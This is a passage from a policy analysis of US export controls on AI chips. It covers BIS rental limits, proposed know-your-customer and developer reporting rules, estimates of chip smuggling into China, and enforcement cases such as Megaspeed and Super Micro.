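If it became law, the Act would settle most of the dispute over BIS's power to regulate future rentals. BIS could regulate the rental itself, without having to treat a new tenant as a transfer. It could also regulate rentals of chips inside the United States, because everything in the country is subject to the export regulations. The Chinese company renting in Virginia could therefore need a licence too. The Act would not set a limit or list the covered customers. BIS would have to write those rules after informing two congressional committees, but would not need their approval.

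The Act also would not settle what the 2023 rule meant. It might even weaken BIS's case, because a defendant could ask why Congress needed to grant a power that BIS had supposedly been using for three years. The first ruling on these questions would most likely come when a company defends itself against a penalty, because the 2018 Act largely exempts BIS from the general statute under which companies challenge federal regulations.

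The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. It is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, does contain provisions on overseas data centres, which the White House added, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

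### Too low or too high?

The law firm WilmerHale calls the 12 million TPP limit "notably low" and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance of 26.9 million TPP a year. The two figures measure different things, since the older one was an allowance for buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries and the new one limits what Chinese companies can use. A better comparison is BIS's May 2025 guidance, which, according to National Law Review, told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts would run some 7,000 chips, about ten times as many as the new limit allows.

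Many ordinary businesses could use 758 H100s. A Chinese bank or games company might need that many to run a popular chatbot abroad, with no intention of training a leading model. Because the limit is fixed, it will cover smaller installations as chips improve, and one rack may eventually be enough. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The rule has therefore affected large deals, but a somewhat higher limit would have covered those too.

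Hawks start from a different principle. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," the Republican Bill Huizenga told the House in January. Taken literally, that means a limit of zero, and Chinese companies can do useful work within the present limit. The 757 H100s it allows would complete a large training run of 2023 or 2024 in about five months at top speed, and in perhaps a year in practice. The H800s that DeepSeek used for its V3 model have 2.7 times the permitted TPP, so the same run within the limit would have taken 2.7 times as long. A company willing to wait could do this, but by the end its model would be well behind the newest ones, which need far more compute.

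A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would not help much with training, which needs fast links between the chips. Running a finished model is easier to split across sites, because each user's question can go to a different one. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and run their models overseas.

But to replace the 1.2 million H100s' worth of computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate by splitting, Chinese companies would need almost 1,600 separate data centres, each just under the limit and none linked to another. Lowering the limit to 6 million would double that number but change little for a company that wants to train a leading model. It would also cover many more small operators, whose tenants BIS would have to check.

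The limit is therefore low enough for its main purpose, and it could reasonably be raised somewhat. A limit two or three times as high would exempt many commercial users and still be far too low for a competitive training cluster. How officials handle applications above the limit matters more. BIS has published no factors for the case-by-case review, and according to ChinaTalk it expects only about a hundred more applications a year. So few applications would mean that either most operators drop their large Chinese tenants without applying, or many keep them without applying and hope that nobody asks.

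## Identity checks and reports by cloud providers and AI developers

A company under a licence duty must wait for the government's answer before it ships, while a company under a reporting duty can go ahead but must give the government certain facts by a certain date. The 25-day notification for weaker data-centre chips bound for China looks like a reporting duty but works more like a licence, because BIS can object before the first shipment.

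As of 6 December 2026, the reports that BIS collects about AI chips come from companies that make or sell hardware. No BIS rule requires American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, or AI developers to report large training runs. Donald Trump ordered a rule on customer verification in 2021, and Joe Biden ordered one on training runs in 2023. The Commerce Department proposed both rules in 2024 but has finalized neither.

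| Who reports | What | How often | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of AI chips to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Parties and their parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity, date | Monthly | Export regulations, section 743.10 | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Suppliers to data centres that run only recommender systems for Chinese companies | Customer, aggregate TPP, checks made | When relying on the exemption | Export regulations, section 744.24 | In force since 19 November 2026, with a conflict in the text |
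| Chip factories working for "authorized" designers | Designer, customer-check form, products, quantities | Quarterly | Export regulations, section 743.9 | In force since early 2025 |
| American cloud providers, also for their foreign resellers | Certificate that they verify foreign customers' identities | Yearly | Emergency powers; Executive Order 13984 | Proposed January 2024, never final; the order stands |
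| The same providers and resellers | Foreign customers' training of certain large models | Within days of each case | Emergency powers; Executive Order 14110 | Proposed January 2024, never final; order revoked |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security, safety tests | Quarterly | Defense Production Act; Executive Order 14110 | Proposed September 2024, never final; order revoked |
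| Owners of clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second | Existence, location and size of the cluster | Quarterly | The same | The same |

### Who is renting the server?

Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021) on 19 January, the last full day of his first term. The order was a response not to AI but to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, attacking American targets from them and dropping the accounts before investigators could trace anyone. Foreign resellers, who buy capacity from American providers and rent it out, made tracing harder. The order told the Commerce Secretary to propose "know your customer" rules for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.

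The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Trump relied on an emergency that Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks.

Commerce took three years to propose a full rule. By then Biden's order had added AI to the task, so the proposal of 29 January 2024 carried out parts of both orders, as Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer* divides the proposal into three parts.

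The first was a written identification programme, which the firm compares to the customer records that banks keep. A provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity. Companies would have had a year after the final rule to build the programme, according to Mondaq (2024). The provider would have kept the customer lists itself, without routinely sending them to the government, and certified each year that its programme was working.

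The second part would have required providers to tell Commerce whenever they had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreigner that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that officials could have inferred such knowledge from wilful blindness. The report would have named the customer and described the training run, including its size, its dates and the chips it used. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Secretary would have decided and published later which models counted. Companies therefore had to comment on the requirement without knowing its scope.

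Under the third part of the proposal, Commerce could have barred or restricted particular foreign customers, or customers from particular countries. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) adds that the Secretary could have granted exemptions. The power to cut off customers helps to explain why cloud companies took a proposal about record-keeping so seriously.

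### Reports from developers and cluster owners

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, went beyond foreign customers and required American developers to report on their own work. It applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks. These companies had to keep the government informed about how they protected their training runs, who held the model's weights and what happened when testers tried to make the model do dangerous things. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

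Until Commerce wrote definitions of its own, the order supplied thresholds:

- A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.
- A cluster counted if its machines stood in one data centre, had fast links to one another and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ when Biden signed the order. Several have since.

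The order rested on two laws. For reports on foreign customers, it used the same emergency powers as Trump's order, so Biden notified Congress in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) that he was taking a further step in the 2015 cyber emergency. Those powers concern foreigners, so Biden could not use them to question an American developer about its own model. He instead used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence. BIS had long used it to survey defence suppliers.

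After testing the questions in a pilot survey, BIS proposed in September 2024 to make the developer reports a regular requirement (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*). Each quarter, a company would have told BIS whether it had passed either threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

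### How long 10²⁶ takes

Suppose a company owns a cluster exactly at the threshold and its training run achieves 40 per cent of the cluster's peak speed. Then:

time = 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

At full speed the run would take just under 12 days. Either way, it is much shorter than a quarter, so a developer could start and finish training a reportable model between two reports. Because BIS would also have asked about the next six months, it would have heard of most such runs before they began, provided companies knew their plans that far ahead.

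The number of chips in this cluster depends on the bit length of the operations, because the order counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s at 16 bits and 50,000 at 8 bits. TPP avoids this problem by weighting speed by bit length.

The cluster's TPP, counted at 16 bits, is 1.6 billion. That is 133 times the 12 million threshold above which a data centre serving Chinese companies now triggers a licence requirement. Running at 40 per cent of peak, a data centre at that threshold would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order was meant for a few of the world's largest AI companies, while the November 2026 control affects operators with a single row of racks.

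### What lapsed and what survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This ended Commerce's instructions to collect reports from developers and cluster owners and to require reports on foreign training runs. Neither proposed rule had become final, so BIS had no regulation to repeal.

Trump's 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, is still in effect. The White House's 2026 notice extending the cyber emergency lists it among the measures that "must continue in effect beyond April 1, 2026", and marks Biden's order as revoked. Commerce could therefore still finish the identity rule, but it shows no sign of doing so. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in a database of federal rules, lists no final rule for the 2024 proposal. The announcements that BIS published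 between July 2025 and November 2026 include neither the identity rule nor the one for developers.

The AI Diffusion Rule briefly brought the 10²⁶ threshold into export law. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least that many operations to any country, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes. For most destinations, officials would have applied a presumption of denial. BIS never enforced the control, and would have had difficulty doing so, because the reports it could have used to identify models above the threshold ended within a week of the rule's publication.

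No BIS rule has replaced the developer reports. California has partly filled the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, which also sets its training threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The act requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It does not require cloud companies to report which models their foreign customers are training.

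### Monthly reports on chips for American companies abroad

In the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, American companies and their subsidiaries can receive AI chips without a licence only if the seller reports each sale. According to National Law Review, a report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users, the exact paragraph of the control list, the product's name, stock number and TPP, the quantity, and the date.

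Sales must be reported by the first business day of the following month. A server maker that shipped to Johor on Monday 30 November had until the next day to report the sale, while reports on December's sales are due on 4 January 2027. Companies that sell through several intermediaries may struggle to report this quickly, particularly because the duty applies to re-exporters and to sellers within a country as well as to the original exporter.

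BIS offers the exemption "provided certain reporting requirements are met", so a sale that was lawful when the chips arrived may become unlicensed if the seller misses the reporting deadline or never files. BIS may be more lenient with sellers who file late in good faith, but the rule has been in force for less than three weeks and nobody outside the agency knows whether it will be.

Suppose the Johor shipment was 1,000 B200s for an American cloud company. BIS will learn that 36 million TPP went to that address, three times the amount that would need a licence if Chinese companies rented it all, but not who rents it. The separate data-centre control requires the seller to ask about tenants and be ready to produce the answers, but not to file them. To get them, BIS would have to pick the site out of the monthly figures and ask the seller.

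### The recommender-system report

A supplier that relies on the exemption for recommender systems files a report online, according to Holland & Knight. Katten says the report must include the customer, the aggregate TPP the customer receives, and the checks the supplier made.

Much of that information reaches BIS third-hand. The tenant tells the data centre what its software does, the data centre tells the supplier, and the supplier tells BIS.

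It is also uncertain whether the report is enough. Katten point to a passage in BIS's explanation of the rule under which data centres already serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Neither the regulation nor BIS's summary of it puts that limit on the exemption. The text of a regulation normally prevails over the explanation printed with it, so the limit probably doesn't apply, but Katten advise operators to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it. If the limit does apply, the 90 days end on 17 February 2027.

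### The foundry reports

The Sophgo affair led to the quarterly reports from chip factories. TSMC had made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, and the chips later turned up in a Huawei processor. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS said it wanted better reporting on newer customers "who may pose a heightened risk of diversion".

A factory must report to BIS when it makes controlled data-centre chips, or chips that BIS presumes to be controlled, for an "authorized" designer. Authorized designers meet general criteria, but American agencies have not yet vetted them. BIS's *Reporting requirements for "front-end fabricators"* (2025) asks for the designer's contact details, a completed customer-check form, and the name, model number and quantity of each product. The first report covered 15 January to 30 April 2025. Later reports cover quarters ending in July, October, January and April, and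 are due within 30 days of the quarter's end. Reports for the quarter in which the November 2026 rule took effect are due by 2 March 2027.

Factories do not report orders from "approved" designers, which the agencies have vetted by name. A factory therefore files nothing about Nvidia, and stops filing about a start-up once it is approved. Reporting works as a kind of probation for designers, and the number subject to it should now be shrinking because authorised status has become temporary.

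Unlike the other reports, these give quantities that do not depend on what a customer says, because the factory makes the chips and counts the wafers itself. However, the factory cannot count the chips that a designer passes on to someone else. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would add a duty to notify BIS of suspected diversion.

### The argument over reporting

One reason to require reports is that the government otherwise knows little about China's use of AI compute abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of China's AI compute that is rented abroad changed so much within 2026 that it is a poor basis for choosing a limit such as 12 million TPP, and BIS published no better estimate. Reporting takes some staff time but doesn't delay or prevent sales. If officials had known in 2023 which data centres had large Chinese tenants, they could have applied a licence rule to those and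 exempted some of the others.

Reports can also give advance warning. Under the September 2024 proposal, BIS would have learned of a 29-day training run up to six months in advance, and could have asked how the developer planned to protect the weights from theft before they existed. Asking after the model's release would be much less useful.

The main weakness of the January 2024 proposal was privacy, because its definition of cloud products covered much more than rented AI chips. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it included content delivery networks, proxy services and services that translate domain names into IP addresses. A foreign blogger could have had to prove her identity to keep a website running. The risk would have been greater for people who use proxies to avoid their own government's surveillance.

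That objection doesn't apply to reports on large training runs. Reaching 10²⁶ operations on H100s at 40 per cent of peak takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A provider already knows who a customer of that size is. Commerce could have required identity checks only above some volume of AI computing, which would have exempted small customers like the blogger.

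An identity programme for every foreign account would have been expensive for small hosting companies, but answering quarterly questions would not have been expensive for the 15 companies asked, which are among the richest in the industry. The threshold that keeps the number of reports so low also misses capable models. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At the chips' top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. A lower threshold would cover such models, but it would also cover more companies and need regular revision as chips improve.

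Developers also worry that reporting could expose their secrets. BIS wanted answers on security measures and on how models behaved under hostile testing. Those answers would be valuable to a rival or a foreign spy, and one office would have held them for the whole industry. The Defense Production Act protects confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. A similar exception in the Export Control Reform Act allowed the release of the H200 licence records in November 2026. Companies that expect publication may still report, but they will have their lawyers write the answers.

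Opponents also had a fair legal objection to the developer reports. The Defense Production Act supports surveys of an industry's capacity to supply the military, and it is a stretch to use it to impose a permanent quarterly duty to describe the safety of commercial software. BIS could reply that the government needs to know which models the armed forces could use and whether foreign spies could steal them. No court ruled on this, because Trump revoked the order first. The Act's power did not depend on the order, so a later president could use it again as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, and the next president could stop using it. Reports that BIS requires as a condition of an export exemption are easier to defend legally, since a company that objects can apply for a licence instead.

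The January 2024 proposal would have applied only to American providers and their resellers, so a Chinese company could have avoided the identity checks by renting the same Nvidia chips from an independent Malaysian operator. The November 2026 rule prevents this by applying according to the chip rather than the provider's nationality, but it leaves out data centres in the United States, which the 2024 proposal would have covered.

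Congress could fill the gap with the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins, the Senate's version mentions remote use of chips to train models that could help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. This is close to the class of models that Commerce left undefined in 2024. BIS would still have to decide how a provider should recognise such a model.

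## Smuggling and enforcement

Smuggled chips don't appear in the reports that sellers file with BIS on lawful shipments, so the size of the illegal trade has to be inferred from indictments, journalists' interviews, online advertisements and customs figures. Three groups have published estimates for 2024 or 2025. All three estimates exceed 100,000 chips a year, but each group says the true number could be much larger or smaller.

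### Counting chips that nobody declares

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the earliest of these estimates. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number may have been as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. On one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. On the other, a front company with a real cloud business buys in bulk and sends on part of what it receives. CNAS ran the model many times with different guesses about the number of fronts and the size of their orders, using press reports where possible.

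Researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They warned that these data were probably unreliable, because a trader can advertise servers he doesn't have and several traders can advertise the same ones.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one based on chips diverted from the lawful supply chain and the other on resale in China. The first starts with the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged by the end of 2025, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts this total for allegations that may be wrong and chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000.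 The second multiplies the number of Chinese traders by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, equal to a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's, so an A100 counts as about a third and a B200 as more than two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at that newsletter, started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and projected the trade through 2025. The table gives all three estimates as Epoch AI restated them.

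| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

In both years, Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power is about 54 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of the number of chips is only 24 to 30 per cent higher. Most of the gap comes from assumptions about which models the smugglers carried. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

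The estimates are also only partly independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's number and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about how many traders there are and how much they sell.

### Why the ranges are so wide

The detection rate matters most. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion has been detected, with a middle value of about 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

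Two suspected schemes make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, and the other Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. If three-quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, and a fifth of the resulting total is false, about 150,000 H100-equivalents remain. These assumptions are roughly the middle values of those used by Epoch AI. The cases don't show what share of all smuggling they represent. If they represent 80 per cent, the total is about 190,000 H100-equivalents. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million.

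The count of traders has the same problem. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 traders, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these ranges gives a very wide estimate.

Customs figures offer a more independent check on estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of export-controlled AI chips, so a Chinese importer has less reason to hide them from customs than a Malaysian exporter does. At the prices in known cases, roughly $18,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 130,000 to 180,000 of them. That is consistent with an estimate in the hundreds of thousands for all routes. But customs records can also differ for reasons other than smuggling,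 such as goods travelling through a third country, and some of these servers may belong to cases that Epoch AI had already counted.

All three estimates count only chips that physically entered China, so they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. None covers 2026. Since the period they cover, the United States has opened a legal route for exporting the H200 to China and charged several alleged smugglers, either of which may have reduced smuggling.

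### Inspectors, fines and the duties of sellers

BIS sends export control officers to visit foreign buyers and check whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. It made over 1,400 of these end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to the proposed findings in an amendment by a Democratic congresswoman (Kamlager-Dove (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*). In 2025 BIS had 11 such officers abroad. If 11 people made all the visits, each would have made about one every two working days, on top of their other duties. The checks cover everything BIS controls, from machine tools to chips. BIS handled over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, or about 32 for every check, and most exports need no licence.

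Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a broker helped stage dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the real ones, which were already in China.

Sellers are supposed to resolve any red flag before they ship. Nvidia also inspects some large installations. A broker told reporters that his $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that BIS now engages less with industry while it concentrates on enforcement, leaving sellers to interpret more of the rules themselves.

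BIS punishes companies mainly with fines. The total rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler's July testimony to the House, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). He cited penalties of $252 million against Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and $95 million against Cadence Design Systems over design software, as well as the Bosch settlement. None of the three cases involved AI chips.

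Kessler also told the committee that his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The administration has asked Congress for a much larger budget.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, whole budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit, budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement unit, positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

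The figures for the whole agency come from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Congress gave BIS less for 2026 than the $313 million the White House requested. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth about 20 times the enforcement unit's annual budget.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call (2026)). That is plausible for BIS as a whole, because the 2025 fines were more than double the unit's current budget. It is less plausible for chip smuggling, because BIS collected its large fines from established companies with assets it could reach, and a shell company in a third country may have nothing left to collect. Stopping chips from being smuggled is a better reason to hire more agents than collecting fines.

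Staffing also constrains enforcement. *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, recounts a November report in The Atlantic that Commerce had moved some BIS agents, usually three or four at a time, to Lutnick's personal security detail. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents. Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against the secretary. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months. The department's inspector general opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November.

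### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was spun off from a Chinese games company in 2023. Bloomberg reported that by late 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the suspicion of smuggling rests largely on the other 50,000. Some of those may have been awaiting installation, since Huang says servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months.

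American officials began investigating in 2024, and Huang testified that he learned of it that year. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed (Raj, in *Explained*). In June Nvidia put the company on its internal no-sale list. Huang later said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections: "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes".

BIS waited another 17 months before adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, its first additions since October 2025 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, which is a much lower standard than proof. One of the seven is a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips (Eastland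 and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*).

A lack of inspectors is unlikely to explain the delay, because adding a name to the list takes a committee vote. Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative's office had all supported the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not acted and said that it "has the pen". Reuters had reported in June that the government was also holding off on adding DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT. A former Commerce official described "an inexplicable refusal to use the tools at their disposal". Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the department's investigation.

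Experts also disagree about the listing's effect. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that BIS left out the footnote that extends the list to foreign-made goods, and argues that the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that the foreign direct product rule for AI chips already covers the most powerful ones. Tom's Hardware is more convincing on chips like the H100. Megaspeed already needed a licence for those from 19 November because it is in Singapore, and the listing changes the review from case by case to a presumption of denial. McGuire's objection holds for weaker chips below the control thresholds, which Megaspeed may still be able to buy from abroad.

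Nobody has yet shown that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. The Justice Department is still investigating, and Singapore is examining whether Megaspeed broke local law (Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*).

### What Nvidia acknowledged

Huang and Nvidia had long denied that anyone was diverting the company's best chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He attributed it to "our customers' customers' customer" and said that the company had found no proof against Megaspeed. He also said that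 Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips or broken export law.

Huang's admission adds little to the evidence on the scale of smuggling, since he gave no number and American courts had already accepted guilty pleas for smuggling Nvidia chips. It matters more for Nvidia's legal position, because the company will now find it harder to claim ignorance about a suspicious order.

Lawmakers also struggled to learn who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. They said Huang had portrayed the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia says it recently formed an export control committee. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed, which would show what the department told the company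 and when (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

### Three cases in court

The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan and an outside broker with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023 and that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

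The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that his trial was to start on 2 November. The sales manager is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

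In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI infers from the plea agreement that 1,776 chips probably reached China. In the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash and arrested two more businessmen.

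On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). Prosecutors allege that he and others used false paperwork and shipped the servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. He paid about $7.6 million for one order of 27 servers with H100s, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers, or about 8,500 chips at the usual eight per server. Lui's name is not in the list of cases that Epoch AI published in April 2026. If the charges are true, a scheme of this size stayed out of public view for about two years, which is some reason to doubt the high end of Epoch AI's range of detection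 rates.

### Seizures against the flow

The $50 million seized in Operation Gatekeeper included some cash. Even if all of it had been chips, it would have amounted to about 1,400 at the price in Lui's order, which was about $35,000 per chip including its share of the server. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, so the seizure would be about 0.3 per cent of the total. In another case, agents stopped ten supercomputers with H100s and a batch of 50 H200s, but 400 A100s had already reached China (Fortune, 2026).

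The criminal cases involve many more chips than the seizures do. Epoch AI counts about 141,000 H100-equivalents in the Super Micro case's servers, a fifth of its median estimate for the whole smuggling trade. Sun's plea confirms that the conspiracy existed, but the number of those servers that reached China is still only alleged. The growing number of prosecutions does not show whether smuggling is rising or falling, because it could result from more smuggling or better detection.

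Punishment has also been slow. The alleged Super Micro scheme ran for more than two years before the indictment, and chips lose much of their value in that time as better ones appear. BIS has five years to bring a case, and its head of enforcement, David Peters, asked Congress in February to extend that to ten. Sentences can be short. In June 2026 a federal court in California gave a Chinese national one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). One case is weak evidence of what a ringleader would get, and Lui faces more than 20 years if convicted on all counts. But CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit on three deals, and a year in prison may not deter people who expect to earn that much.

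CNAS suggested paying informants a share of the penalties, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for reports of financial fraud. The SEC's programme has helped to collect at least $7 billion since 2011. A similar programme would suit chip smuggling well, because large-scale diversion needs warehouse staff, freight agents and accountants, any of whom could report it. CNAS also wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, so that inspectors would not have to locate every chip themselves.

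## Checking where an exported chip is

Congress is close to requiring checks that would show whether an exported AI chip has gone to China. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the Chip Security Act had been introduced in the House with eight sponsors from both parties. Congressional leaders have now cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence act.

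### Inspections, certificates and signals

The bill allows more than one method. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, by the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga (2025), lists three that the Commerce Department could accept and leaves room for others that show a chip's location "with significant confidence".

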